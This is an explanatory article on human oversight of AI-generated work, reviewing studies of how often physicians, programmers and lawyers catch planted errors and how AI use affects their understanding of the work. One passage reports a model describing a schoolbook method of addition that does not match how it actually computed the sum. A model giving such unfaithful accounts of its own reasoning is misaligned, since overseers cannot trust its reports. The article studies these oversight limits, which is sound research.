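# Human oversight of AI-generated work when users cannot verify its justification

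## What does it mean to have a correct answer without its justification?

Human oversight of AI-generated work means having a person check what an AI system has produced before anyone relies on it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write software, legal drafts, medical summaries and mathematical proofs. Much of this work is correct, but the person who asked for it often cannot say why. The justification of an output is the reasons or evidence that make it right. A user can have a correct output without its justification, as a pupil does after copying the right answer from the back of a textbook.

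Suppose a developer at a school asks an AI system for a Python function that turns a student's scores into a letter grade. The school's rule is to drop the lowest score, average the rest, round to the nearest whole number with halves going up, and give an A from 93, an A− from 90, a B+ from 87 and so on. The function passes all six of the developer's tests, including one where an average of 89.5 should give an A−. But it uses Python's built-in rounding, which rounds an exact half to the nearest even number. So 89.5 becomes 90, as the school wants, but 92.5 becomes 92, and a student with that average gets an A− instead of an A. The function also crashes for a student with only one score, because dropping the lowest leaves nothing to average. This term no student has an average like 92.5 and every student has several scores, so all the grades are right.

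The developer has correct grades. Whether the developer has anything else is a separate matter, and there are four other things to have.

| What a user may have | In the case of the grade function |
| --- | --- |
| A correct output | Every student this term gets the grade that the school's rule prescribes |
| Grounds to accept the output | Six passed tests |
| The ability to rebuild the reasoning | Being able to work out, without the AI, why these steps in this order carry out the school's rule |
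| Knowledge of where the output could fail | Knowing about the average of 92.5 and the student with one score |
| An account of how the model produced the output | Knowing which computations inside the model led to this line of code rather than another |

A person can have a correct answer without grounds for believing it, or grounds for believing an answer that is wrong. Before the developer ran any tests, this term's grades were already going to be correct, but the developer had no grounds to think so. Next year, when an average is 92.5, the developer will still have the six passed tests as grounds, but the grade will be wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct once it had passed its unit tests, which are small automatic tests of single parts of a program.

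Being able to rebuild the reasoning is also different from knowing its weak points. A colleague who has had trouble with Python's rounding before may spot the problem immediately without understanding the rest of the function. A developer who can derive every step from the school's rule may still mistakenly believe that Python rounds halves up. The interview rubric in *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026), written for a first programming course, likewise lists explaining passages of code and anticipating edge cases (unusual inputs at the limits of what a program can handle) as separate signs of understanding.

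*Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) measured how well 247 students in an operating systems course could explain programs they had submitted, with AI assistance allowed. An AI examiner asked each student three questions about particular lines. One AI grader scored the transcript, and another, which never saw the examination, scored the quality of the code. Scores on the automated tests were clustered at the maximum, so they could not be used to distinguish between students. Students' explanation scores had almost no correlation with their code quality scores (rank correlation −0.073, 95% confidence interval −0.205 to 0.063), but did rise with their grade averages (0.419). Sarne and colleagues have not compared their AI graders with human examiners, so these results call for some caution. They also cite evidence of a similar gap from before AI assistants were in common use,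 a 2021 study by Lehtinen and colleagues in which about a third of introductory students whose programs passed the tests struggled to explain them.

The developer almost certainly does not know how the model produced the function, and the model's makers may not know either. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a specific output. This matters a good deal for predicting what a model will do next, but much less for justifying the grades, because the school's rule and the definition of Python's rounding determine whether the function is right.

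### Checking the work and answering for it

Verification is any procedure that gives a person grounds to accept or reject an output. Running the six tests, working out a few grades by hand, and asking a colleague to read the code are all verification. None of these requires the developer to understand the function, and some give much stronger grounds than others.

"Explanation" is a looser word than "justification". *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an explanation as evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or its process. That definition covers both the reasons the grades are right and a description of how the system arrived at the code. Phillips and colleagues also separate an explanation's accuracy from a decision's accuracy, since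 a system can accurately describe how it reached a wrong answer.

Mitchell and colleagues define oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. People put in a position to intervene may still be unable to. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for effective oversight, lists expertise and a correct understanding of the situation among an overseer's needs, along with authority and willingness to act. The school's developer has the authority to reject the grade function but, without knowing about the rounding, has no reason to do so.

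Accountability mostly applies afterwards. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a court or a superior. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Because accountability concerns conduct, a school that receives a parent's complaint can ask the developer why six tests seemed enough, which is a different question from whether the function rounds properly.

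The reviewer checks AI-generated work before use, and the signer takes formal responsibility for it. These may be different people. In a small school the developer may do both jobs, but in a larger one a registrar may sign the grade list without having seen the code.

### What a language model does when someone asks for its reasons

The developer could ask the AI why the function works. A language model would write its answer the same way it wrote the function, one small piece at a time, with each piece depending on the text before it. That text now includes the function and the question, and the model continues it in a way that its training has made likely. It has no written log of its earlier computation to consult. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites Sarkar's argument that self-explanations come from the same process as any other output, without access to information about that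 process.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) shows part of how one of the company's Claude models adds 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit precisely, and together they give 95. But when a user asks how it got the answer, the model describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations that people had written, but had to find its own way of doing them.

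The model's explanation that it carried the 1 is false as a report of its computation, but it still justifies the answer, because carrying the 1 does show that 36 plus 59 is 95. The developer can likewise check the model's justification without knowing how the model works inside. If the model writes that Python rounds halves up, the developer can look that up and find it false. If the model instead points out the trouble with 92.5, the developer can run that case. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports what actually produced the output, and merely plausible if it only sounds right. Even a faithful explanation would not settle whether the grades are correct.

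Models probably have some access to their own workings. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) followed models through training and found that their self-descriptions came to match their behaviour without any explicit training for self-report, though much later than the behaviour appeared. Because a model could have learned this correlation separately, the study also looks for evidence that the self-description and the behaviour share a cause. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that targeted training can make self-reports more faithful, but they still class such reports as relatively weak evidence that needs independent confirmation.

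People are poorly prepared for a correct answer without its justification. When a human expert explains why a solution works, listeners usually take the explanation as a sign that the expert understands the subject. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) questions whether that inference holds for language models, which can produce fluent explanations whether or not they understand the subject.

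### The capability–comprehension gap

The grade function example covers one program at one moment. *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to people who work this way for a long time. It describes a capability–comprehension gap, in which performance with AI assistance improves while the user's own understanding of the task deteriorates.

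In their account, experts who build a solution themselves decide which assumptions matter, notice missing evidence, and think through how the solution might fail. When an AI system delivers the finished product, experts no longer have occasion to do this and are left checking whether the result looks plausible. Fluent output also leads people to stop checking once an answer sounds right, where previously they would have tried it against counterexamples first. Unexamined assumptions then accumulate. Lin and colleagues call this cognitive debt (others call it comprehension debt), and it goes unnoticed while the outputs are good. At the school, the developer might have the AI add weightings, then exemptions, then transfer credits, each passing its tests, until nobody on the staff could explain how a grade is calculated.

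Lin and colleagues propose a minimum, the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. It is the least task-relevant understanding that a person must retain, in a given field and role, for oversight to remain meaningful. They break it down into three capacities and hold that strength in one cannot make up for the loss of another:

- Verification capacity is the ability to try to prove an output wrong, as the developer would by feeding the function an average of 92.5.
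- Reconstruction capacity is the ability to rebuild the reasoning when something has failed, under time pressure and without an AI summary. A developer who has it can take a parent's complaint and find the step that produced the A−.
- Boundary awareness is the ability to recognise that a task should not proceed. The student who transferred in last week and has a single score needs a person's decision, and someone has to notice that.

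These correspond fairly closely to grounds, rebuilding and knowledge of failure in the table above, with one difference. A developer can have grounds from tests that somebody else wrote, whereas verification capacity is the person's own ability to find fault. Knowledge of the model's internal process has no place on the list. Lin and colleagues argue that displaying an AI's rationale does little for a person who could not have regenerated it unaided. (Their abstract lists interaction design and institutional support in place of reconstruction and boundary awareness, but those are means of preserving understanding and not things that a person understands.)

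Automation bias, complacency and deskilling are older concepts closely related to this one. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough scrutiny at the moment of decision. The developer who sees six passes and releases the function without another look may be showing it. But as Lin and colleagues point out, a person can question every output today and still lose, over months, the understanding that good questions require. It is also possible to accept an output unchecked on a busy afternoon and still be quite able to analyse it. Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that usually performs well. A more watchful developer would notice the wrong grade sooner, but might be no better at finding the line that caused it. Deskilling is the loss of the ability to do a task by hand because a machine has taken it over. The threshold requires less than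 full manual skill, since the developer may forget Python's syntax but has to be able to reason about what must hold for every grade and how the program could violate it.

The usual remedies also differ. Automation bias is treated with warnings, complacency with alerts, and deskilling with periodic manual practice, so a wrong diagnosis can waste the effort. It is hard to tell from results alone which condition is present. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) discusses an observational study of colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a camera. After hospitals introduced AI-assisted detection, the rate at which doctors found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The drop suggests deskilling, but the study alone cannot separate lost skill from changes in effort or in the mix of patients.

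Lin and colleagues give the least support for their claim that oversight often collapses at a critical point instead of declining steadily. Theirs is a position paper that reports no experiment, and the graph illustrating the collapse is a schematic with no data. They argue that AI assistance covers for missing understanding in routine cases, so nothing seems wrong until an anomaly demands a reconstruction that the person can no longer perform. This seems a good reason to expect people to *discover* the loss suddenly, but it does not show that the loss itself is sudden, because understanding could decline steadily and the first hard case would still come as a shock.

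A mathematical model in Gan and Gan shows how that can happen. In their numerical illustration, an organisation with a very informative automated checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works. The organisation no longer finds routine practice worthwhile, and it catches 21.5% of errors when the checker first fails. With a less informative checker, it catches 86.8% while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. These figures come from assumed values, not from a real organisation. Skill in the model declines gradually, but the abrupt drop in errors caught comes from losing the checker.

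Lin and colleagues also address the objection that more capable AI will make human understanding unnecessary. They argue that fewer failures give people fewer chances to practise, which leaves them less prepared for the rare cases that matter. How worrying this is depends on how rare and how serious those cases are, which they do not estimate.

### An older form of the problem

Most of this worry predates language models. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about industrial plants and aircraft flight decks, where designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to monitor the machinery and take over when it failed. Manual skills fade without use, and knowledge of a process develops only through using it and seeing the results, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may be inexperienced when an emergency comes. The first automated plants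 relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, but later generations of operators would not have those skills. Bainbridge thought it was perhaps the final irony that the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes generative AI as extending this shift from supervising automated processes to evaluating AI-generated work. Some of the difficulty eases, since Bainbridge's operator could not check a computer's decisions in real time, while a developer can spend a week checking a grade function. But Bainbridge also described "an impossible task" that remains. If an organisation uses the computer because human judgement is not adequate to the task, the person checking it has no obvious standard for deciding which of its answers to accept.

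## How often do professionals catch errors in AI-generated work?

Researchers can test people in the position Bainbridge described, reviewing an automated answer with no obvious standard to judge it by. They usually plant errors in AI output, so they know what there is to find, and count what reviewers miss. The catch rate is the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer notices and deals with, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer flags as faulty. Few studies report both rates, and the first trial below reports only the quality of the physicians' final answers.

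### Physicians given flawed diagnoses

A randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (*NEJM AI*, April 2026), gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered critical evaluation of a model's output. They could consult conventional resources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. For 22 physicians, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. The other 22 received unaltered recommendations. Physicians given flawed advice averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. For first-choice diagnosis alone, the scores were 76.1% and 90.5%.

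These scores measure diagnostic reasoning as a whole rather than how often physicians caught errors. The trial's registration, Akhtar and colleagues' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes a scoring system that awards points for up to three plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against them, the first choice, and sensible next steps. A physician who accepts a wrong leading diagnosis can therefore still earn points on the other parts. The averages also include three cases in which the advice contained no errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the physicians given flawed advice must have averaged about 62% on the other three, by either measure. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the faulty advice was probably larger than the averages suggest.

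The trial shows that 20 hours of AI training were not enough to prevent the drop. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026), a newsletter article by a physician, goes further and concludes that the training made no difference to automation bias. The trial could not test this, because every participant was trained.

In their reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise a different objection. They attribute the effect to wrong information in general rather than to AI specifically. If they are right, a physician who got the same wrong diagnosis from a senior colleague would presumably have done just as badly. The trial cannot settle this because all the advice came from the same AI system.

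A trial that could settle it would give physicians identical advice, word for word, and tell half of them that it came from an AI system and half that it came from a human specialist. Within each half, some of the advice would be wrong. If wrong advice cost as many points under either label, Zwaan and colleagues would be right. If it cost more under the AI label, that would be evidence of automation bias proper. (It could also cost less, if physicians are more suspicious of AI than of specialists.)

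Such a trial would also need a group that receives no advice. Without one, it is unclear how much of the 11.6-point gap comes from the harm of wrong advice and how much from the benefit of correct advice to the other group. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians using a language model with physicians using conventional resources, but it examined whether the model improved reasoning. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a trial of misleading AI explanations with 111 medical students, included a control group that received no explanations.

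Some evidence from outside medicine suggests that people working with AI can do worse than they would have alone. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) discusses an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave business consultants an ordinary-looking task, chosen because the AI model handled it badly. Consultants with the model finished faster than those without it but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right.

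The dispute over the trial matters more for choosing a remedy than for deciding whether a hospital can rely on physicians to stop a model's mistakes, because the mistakes got through on either reading. Warnings about AI might reduce automation bias, but they would do little for people who struggle to reject plausible wrong information from any source. A follow-up trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tests one possible remedy.

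### Catch rates in clinical text

A September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* comes closer to directly measuring how often professionals catch errors. Junior clinicians in simulated encounters assessed medical information from GPT-4o that contained hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). According to Ashoo, they detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians detected none. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher. Ashoo notes that these results may not apply to experienced physicians.

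Practising physicians did better in an earlier study, though still not well. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the work of Biro and colleagues (2025), who asked 20 primary care physicians to answer 18 patient messages. Each message came with an AI-drafted reply, and four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician addressed all four adequately. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that for each error, 13 to 15 physicians failed to address it adequately. Biro and colleagues judged the final replies, so a physician who noticed an error but corrected it badly counted as having missed it. In a survey, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

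The type of error may also affect how often reviewers catch it, but the evidence is mixed. *For the record*, a review of voice-based note-taking in healthcare, suggests that omissions may be especially hard to find because the reader has to notice what is missing. But *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a planted-error study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught omissions at about the same rate as objective errors.

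Human review sometimes works very well. *For the record* cites a study in which it reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. One likely reason reviewers catch these errors more often than a language model's is that a misheard word often makes its sentence nonsensical, while a language model's false statement usually reads as smoothly as a true one.

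Reviewers may also do better when finding errors is their whole task. For *RadMatch* (2026), a benchmark for methods that score radiology reports, four radiologists logged errors in reports without knowing how many the researchers had planted. They logged 1.3 errors per reading in reports with one or two planted errors, 2.7 in reports with three or four, and 4.2 in reports with five to seven. The logged errors were not necessarily the planted ones, so these figures are not catch rates, but they suggest that the radiologists read much more closely than the reviewers of the patient messages did. In 32 readings of reports with no planted errors, they logged only three errors, none of which they considered significant. There is little other evidence of how often careful reviewers raise false alarms.

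### Programmers and lawyers

In an experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 Python users, most of intermediate ability, each completed six programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the supplied checks in two. In the other two, it had a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke a requirement or failed on an edge case. The instructions said that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 such tasks with usable results (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking them whether they were sure would have exposed few of the failures.

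Skill made a difference. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the defect rather than finding it. The type of defect mattered even more than skill, with success ranging from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a single catch rate for programmers would mean little without a description of the defects.

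Equivalent figures for law are mostly missing. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, argues that lawyers need to know how often AI tools fail, how badly, and how likely someone is to catch the failure before it does harm. Existing studies measure only how often the tools fail. Williams cites one in which commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries.

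In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found over 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number rises each year. This count includes only errors that reached a court, so it can't be used to work out how often lawyers catch them. A thousand misses could mean that lawyers caught half of 2,000 fabrications, or 99% of 100,000. Fabricated citations are also among the easier errors to check, since anyone with access to a legal database can look for the case. Williams points out that if a draft leaves out a controlling authority, nothing in the text indicates the gap, and a reviewer can find it only by redoing the research.

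### How many errors are left after the review

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs and 5% of them are faulty. A reviewer with the junior clinicians' catch rate of 15.8% finds about 8 of the 50 faulty outputs and passes the other 42. If the reviewer fixes those 8, the share of faulty outputs falls from 5% to 4.2%. Reducing the AI's error rate by about a sixth would have the same effect without review. A reviewer with the programmers' catch rate of 39% would still pass about 30 of the 50.

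The AI's error rate can be much higher than 5%. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three commercial products that draft clinical notes from recorded consultations, found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of 565 notes. The failure rate depends heavily on the standard applied, and ranged from 28% to 97% of sampled notes. The table below applies the 15.8% catch rate to three error rates and adds false alarms for reviewers who wrongly flag 1% or 10% of sound outputs. The radiologists' three entries in 32 readings come to about 9%, if each was in a different reading.

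| Faulty outputs in 1,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms at 1% | False alarms at 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 313 | 49 | 264 | 7 | 69 |
| 50 | 8 | 42 | 10 | 95 |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 99 |

With 50 faulty outputs and a false alarm rate of 10%, the reviewer flags about 103 outputs, of which only 8 are faulty. With 10 faulty outputs, the reviewer flags about 101, of which 2 are faulty. As the AI improves, the number of false alarms hardly changes because nearly all the outputs were already sound, but fewer of the flagged outputs contain real errors.

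False alarms take up time and can introduce errors when the reviewer changes something that was right. In the middle row, if more than about one in twelve of the 95 needless corrections introduces an error, the review adds more errors than it removes. None of the studies above measured how often this happens, and the one-in-twelve figure depends entirely on the assumed rates.

Whether adding reviewers helps depends on how the organisation combines their verdicts. Suppose three people each have a 15.8% chance of catching a given error and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm on correct work, independently of one another. If two must agree to reject an output, they catch under 7% of errors, fewer than one person would alone. If any one of them can reject it, they catch about 40%, but false alarms rise to 27%. The 40% is optimistic because real reviewers are unlikely to be independent. An error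 that looks plausible to one probably looks plausible to the others.

### Why rarer errors may be harder to catch

The table assumes that the catch rate stays the same however often the AI is wrong, but research on visual search suggests that it may fall as errors become rarer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which undergraduates classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. The students knew in advance what proportion was cancerous. When it was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. As cancerous cells became more common, the students missed fewer of them and raised more false alarms, which suggests that people become less willing to report a rare thing, not simply less able to see it. Taking a majority vote among seven students increased the miss rate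 at 10%, for the same reason as with the three reviewers above.

The students were judging cells, not AI drafts, so the size of the effect may be different for drafts. But if the direction is the same, most planted-error experiments overstate how well reviewers catch errors. Qazi and colleagues put errors in half of the cases, and Biro and colleagues in 4 of 18 drafts. Those proportions are not far from what *One note in three* found for clinical notes, but they are far higher than a reviewer would see with a system that is wrong 1% of the time.

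*Looks Fine to Me* offers a hint of how this might happen over a working day. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when the agent had visibly failed on the task just before, but in only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. The second group had only six people, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, if one correct result is enough to make reviewers less vigilant, those who review a system that is nearly always right will be less vigilant most of the time.

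Checking less may also be reasonable. Lijo models a reviewer who weighs the time spent looking for an error against the cost of letting it through. If an error is present, finding it takes κ minutes of looking on average, and the chance of not having found it shrinks exponentially with time. Repairing an error takes R minutes, while one that escapes costs c minutes later on. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as the chance that an undetected error remains, multiplied by (c − R)/κ, is greater than one. The reviewer should therefore stop when that chance has fallen to

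κ / (c − R).

This expression does not include the AI's error rate. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, which gives 0.85%. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the reviewer should check for about 9 minutes and will catch 83% of the errors. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the reviewer should check for less than a minute and will catch about 15%. In both cases, between 8 and 9 of every 1,000 outputs are faulty and get through. A more accurate AI therefore saves the reviewer time but does not make the finished work more reliable until its error rate falls below 0.85%, at which point checking is no longer worthwhile. Lijo shows that this exact result depends on the assumed search process, and that the rate of escaped errors does not stay constant under other assumptions.

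In this model, a catch rate of 15% can be reasonable for a reviewer with a good system and limited time, but checking so little would be a serious mistake if the AI were wrong more often than the reviewer believed. When both the true and the believed error rates are high enough to justify some checking, a reviewer who believes the AI errs ten times less often than it does lets through ten times as many errors. Lijo tested over-trust on an AI reviewer, not on people. The AI reviewer let no wrong figures through when told the drafting system's true error rate, but let one through in 22.5% of the briefs it checked when told a rate ten times too low.

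Reviewers who are sensibly saving time check more when a missed error would do more harm. The junior clinicians do not fit this pattern, because they did no better when the stakes were higher. They may have checked harder but lacked the knowledge to recognise the errors. Or the stakes may not have felt real, since nobody comes to harm in a simulated encounter. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by paying reviewers for each error they catch, varying the payment, and recording how long they look.

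## Do people understand the work they make with AI, and can that understanding be kept?

A reviewer who doesn't know enough to recognise an error gains little from looking harder. The person most likely to know enough about a computer program used to be its author, who had to work out what each part was for in order to write it. Someone who gets a program from an AI system still has to describe the task, read the result and make it run, and probably learns something about the code by doing so. Researchers have mostly used programmers to study whether people understand the work they make with AI, because researchers can alter a program and ask its author precise questions about it, which is harder with a diagnosis or a legal brief.

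### Finding planted errors in one's own code

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) compared how well people understood code they had written alone, code they had produced with a chatbot, and code they had never seen. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers who knew some Java. The three small tasks were removing the last line break from a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating an invoice. Each participant did one task without a language model and another with a chatbot running Qwen3-32B, a model small enough for the researchers to host themselves. For the third task, the participant only read the description. The study used a crossover design, in which the researchers varied which task went with which condition. Participants did not know that their understanding would be tested afterward.

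Once a participant's two programs had passed the researchers' tests, the experimenter put four mutations into each. A mutation is a small change that makes the code behave wrongly but still lets it run, such as an off-by-one number or a reversed condition. A ready-made solution to the third task, which the participant had not seen, contained five mutations. The participants then searched all three programs for the mutations without outside help.

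| | Written alone | Written with the chatbot | Never seen before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mutations found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average length of the search | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Wrong markings | 3 of 127 | 4 of 116 | 17 of 134 |
| Seconds per mutation found, adjusted for experience, skill and task | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |

People searched 20% faster and found 11% more mutations (8.5 percentage points) in their own code than in code they made with the chatbot. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak (p = 0.043 for the adjusted times). The difference between chatbot code and unseen code is much clearer. People understood code they made with the chatbot considerably better than code they had never seen, but somewhat less well than code they wrote themselves.

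Memory explains part of this result. Participants said they had found 59.3% of the mutations in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34.3% in the chatbot code. Oertel and colleagues acknowledge that their test may partly measure recall. This is an important limitation for oversight, because remembering the original helps people spot a change to code that used to be right, but not an error that was there from the start. The result is therefore more relevant to maintaining code than to catching an AI system's own mistakes.

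The chatbot cut average programming time from 24 minutes 41 seconds to 14 minutes 31 seconds. The extra half-minute of searching is trivial compared with the ten minutes saved. The more serious problem is that participants missed about 0.8 mutations per program instead of 0.46. They could have spent some of the saved time on checking, but ten said they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one described the process as "tests pass, zap, done." Screen recordings show that participants ran their programs and tests about equally often with and without the chatbot.

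How people used the chatbot seems to have affected how quickly they searched. Oertel and colleagues measured how much of each final program came from the chatbot and how much of the task description the participant had copied into the prompts. Participants who did more of either searched more slowly, and those who did a lot of both were slower still. However, participants chose how to use the chatbot, so those who were less interested in the task may have copied more and also searched less well. The researchers also had not planned this analysis in advance.

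Participants had some idea of how well they understood their programs. Of the 33 who gave ratings, 12 rated their understanding higher for the code they had written alone, 3 rated it higher for the chatbot code, and 18 saw no difference. Higher ratings were associated with faster searches. This is compatible with the experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, where programmers were confident in code with defects they had missed, because a person can have a fair sense of how well they know a program without knowing whether it contains an error.

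### When the AI writes nearly everything

Oertel's participants had to move code from a chat window into their programs and often had to repair it. In the researchers' own trials, the model never solved the grading task on its first attempt. A coding agent edits the files itself, so the person has less to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. Half used an agent. The others used a chatbot that supplied only generic snippets of up to five lines, so these students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

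The students who used the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they then scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on twelve questions about their own code. The gap appeared in three of the four types of question, but not in those that showed students a piece of their code and asked how the site would behave if that code changed. The agent users may therefore have been less familiar with their code without being much worse at reasoning about a piece of it when they could see it.

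Next, everyone had twenty minutes to add features with only the restricted chatbot to help. The two groups did about equally well, apparently because the agent users' better starting code offset their weaker knowledge of it. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first version, the students who had written their own code did better.

The agent also hid differences in skill. Among students with the restricted chatbot, those who had scored higher on an initial web programming test built better sites. With the agent, novices' sites were about as good as experts', but the novices understood theirs less. A teacher or manager who sees only the finished site can't tell whether a novice or an expert made it.

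Understanding one program is different from learning something that helps with the next. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this kind of learning with 52 developers who had to use Trio, a Python library (ready-made code for other programs to use) that was new to them. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% for the group that had used AI and 67% for the group that hadn't, with the largest gap on questions about debugging. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance.

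Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns. Those who handed over all the coding finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Those who had the AI generate code and then worked to understand it took 24 minutes and scored 86%. Those who repeatedly asked the AI to find and fix their bugs did worst, taking 31 minutes and scoring 24%. There were only 26 AI users across the six patterns, so each average covers about four people, and the developers chose their own way of working. Shen and Tamkin attribute the better scores of the group without AI to the errors its members ran into and had to resolve themselves. Similarly, five of Oertel's participants said they knew where to look for mutations because they had made mistakes while programming.

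Not every study has found a loss of understanding. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), Qiao and colleagues gave 15 participants tasks in an existing body of code. Participants worked faster and passed more tests with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, but the researchers detected no improvement in comprehension and reported no decline. Participants who understood the code better had spent more time going back to inspect and revise it.

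According to Oertel and colleagues, Alakmeh and colleagues (2026) found no major difference in comprehension between people working with and without AI. But the study had only 21 participants and could easily have missed one. With two equal groups, it would have detected a difference as large as Shen and Tamkin's only about one time in three. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes the types of novice that Alakmeh and colleagues identified: self-sufficient developers, "understanding-gated" developers, and developers steered by the AI. The last group did well with AI but struggled to explain what they had done or apply it elsewhere. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, cite the same study as evidence that understanding suffers, because of that group's difficulties.

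Both readings are possible because the average hides large differences between people. Averages also hide variation in education more broadly. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (Mahmoud, 2026) discusses a meta-analysis of generative AI in science and engineering teaching. Its average benefit disappeared after a correction for unpublished results, and the likely effects in individual settings ranged from harmful to helpful. It seems fairly safe to conclude that people who hand over most of a task to AI understand the result less well, but the evidence that any use of AI has this effect is much weaker.

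### How comprehension debt builds up

These experiments lasted an hour or two. In a project that lasts for months, work that people accept before anyone understands it well enough to explain, change or repair it builds up as comprehension debt. Ahmad (2026), in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, credits the term to the programmer Jason Gorman. It is an analogy with technical debt, an older name for the extra work that shortcuts in the code create later. Automated tools can find some technical debt by scanning the code, but they can't find comprehension debt this way because it lies in what the developers don't know.

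Ahmad analysed 621 diaries by 207 students in Sweden, who spent eight weeks building an app in teams. They could use AI however they liked. Some pasted whole layout files into ChatGPT, described the change they wanted, and used whatever came back. This worked until a later stage of the project required changes to the same code. One student then "had a really hard time to even understand simplest syntax".

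The diaries describe three other routes into debt. ChatGPT often lacked access to the rest of the project, so students had to adapt code they did not understand. Some students came to rely on AI and stopped reading documentation or tracing errors themselves. Some accepted wrong code because they knew too little to recognise the mistakes. Ahmad argues that the first three routes make this last one worse, since the students who most need to check the AI's work have had the least practice at it. The diaries are good evidence that these things happen, but they can't show how often, or how much the students understood, because Ahmad did not test them.

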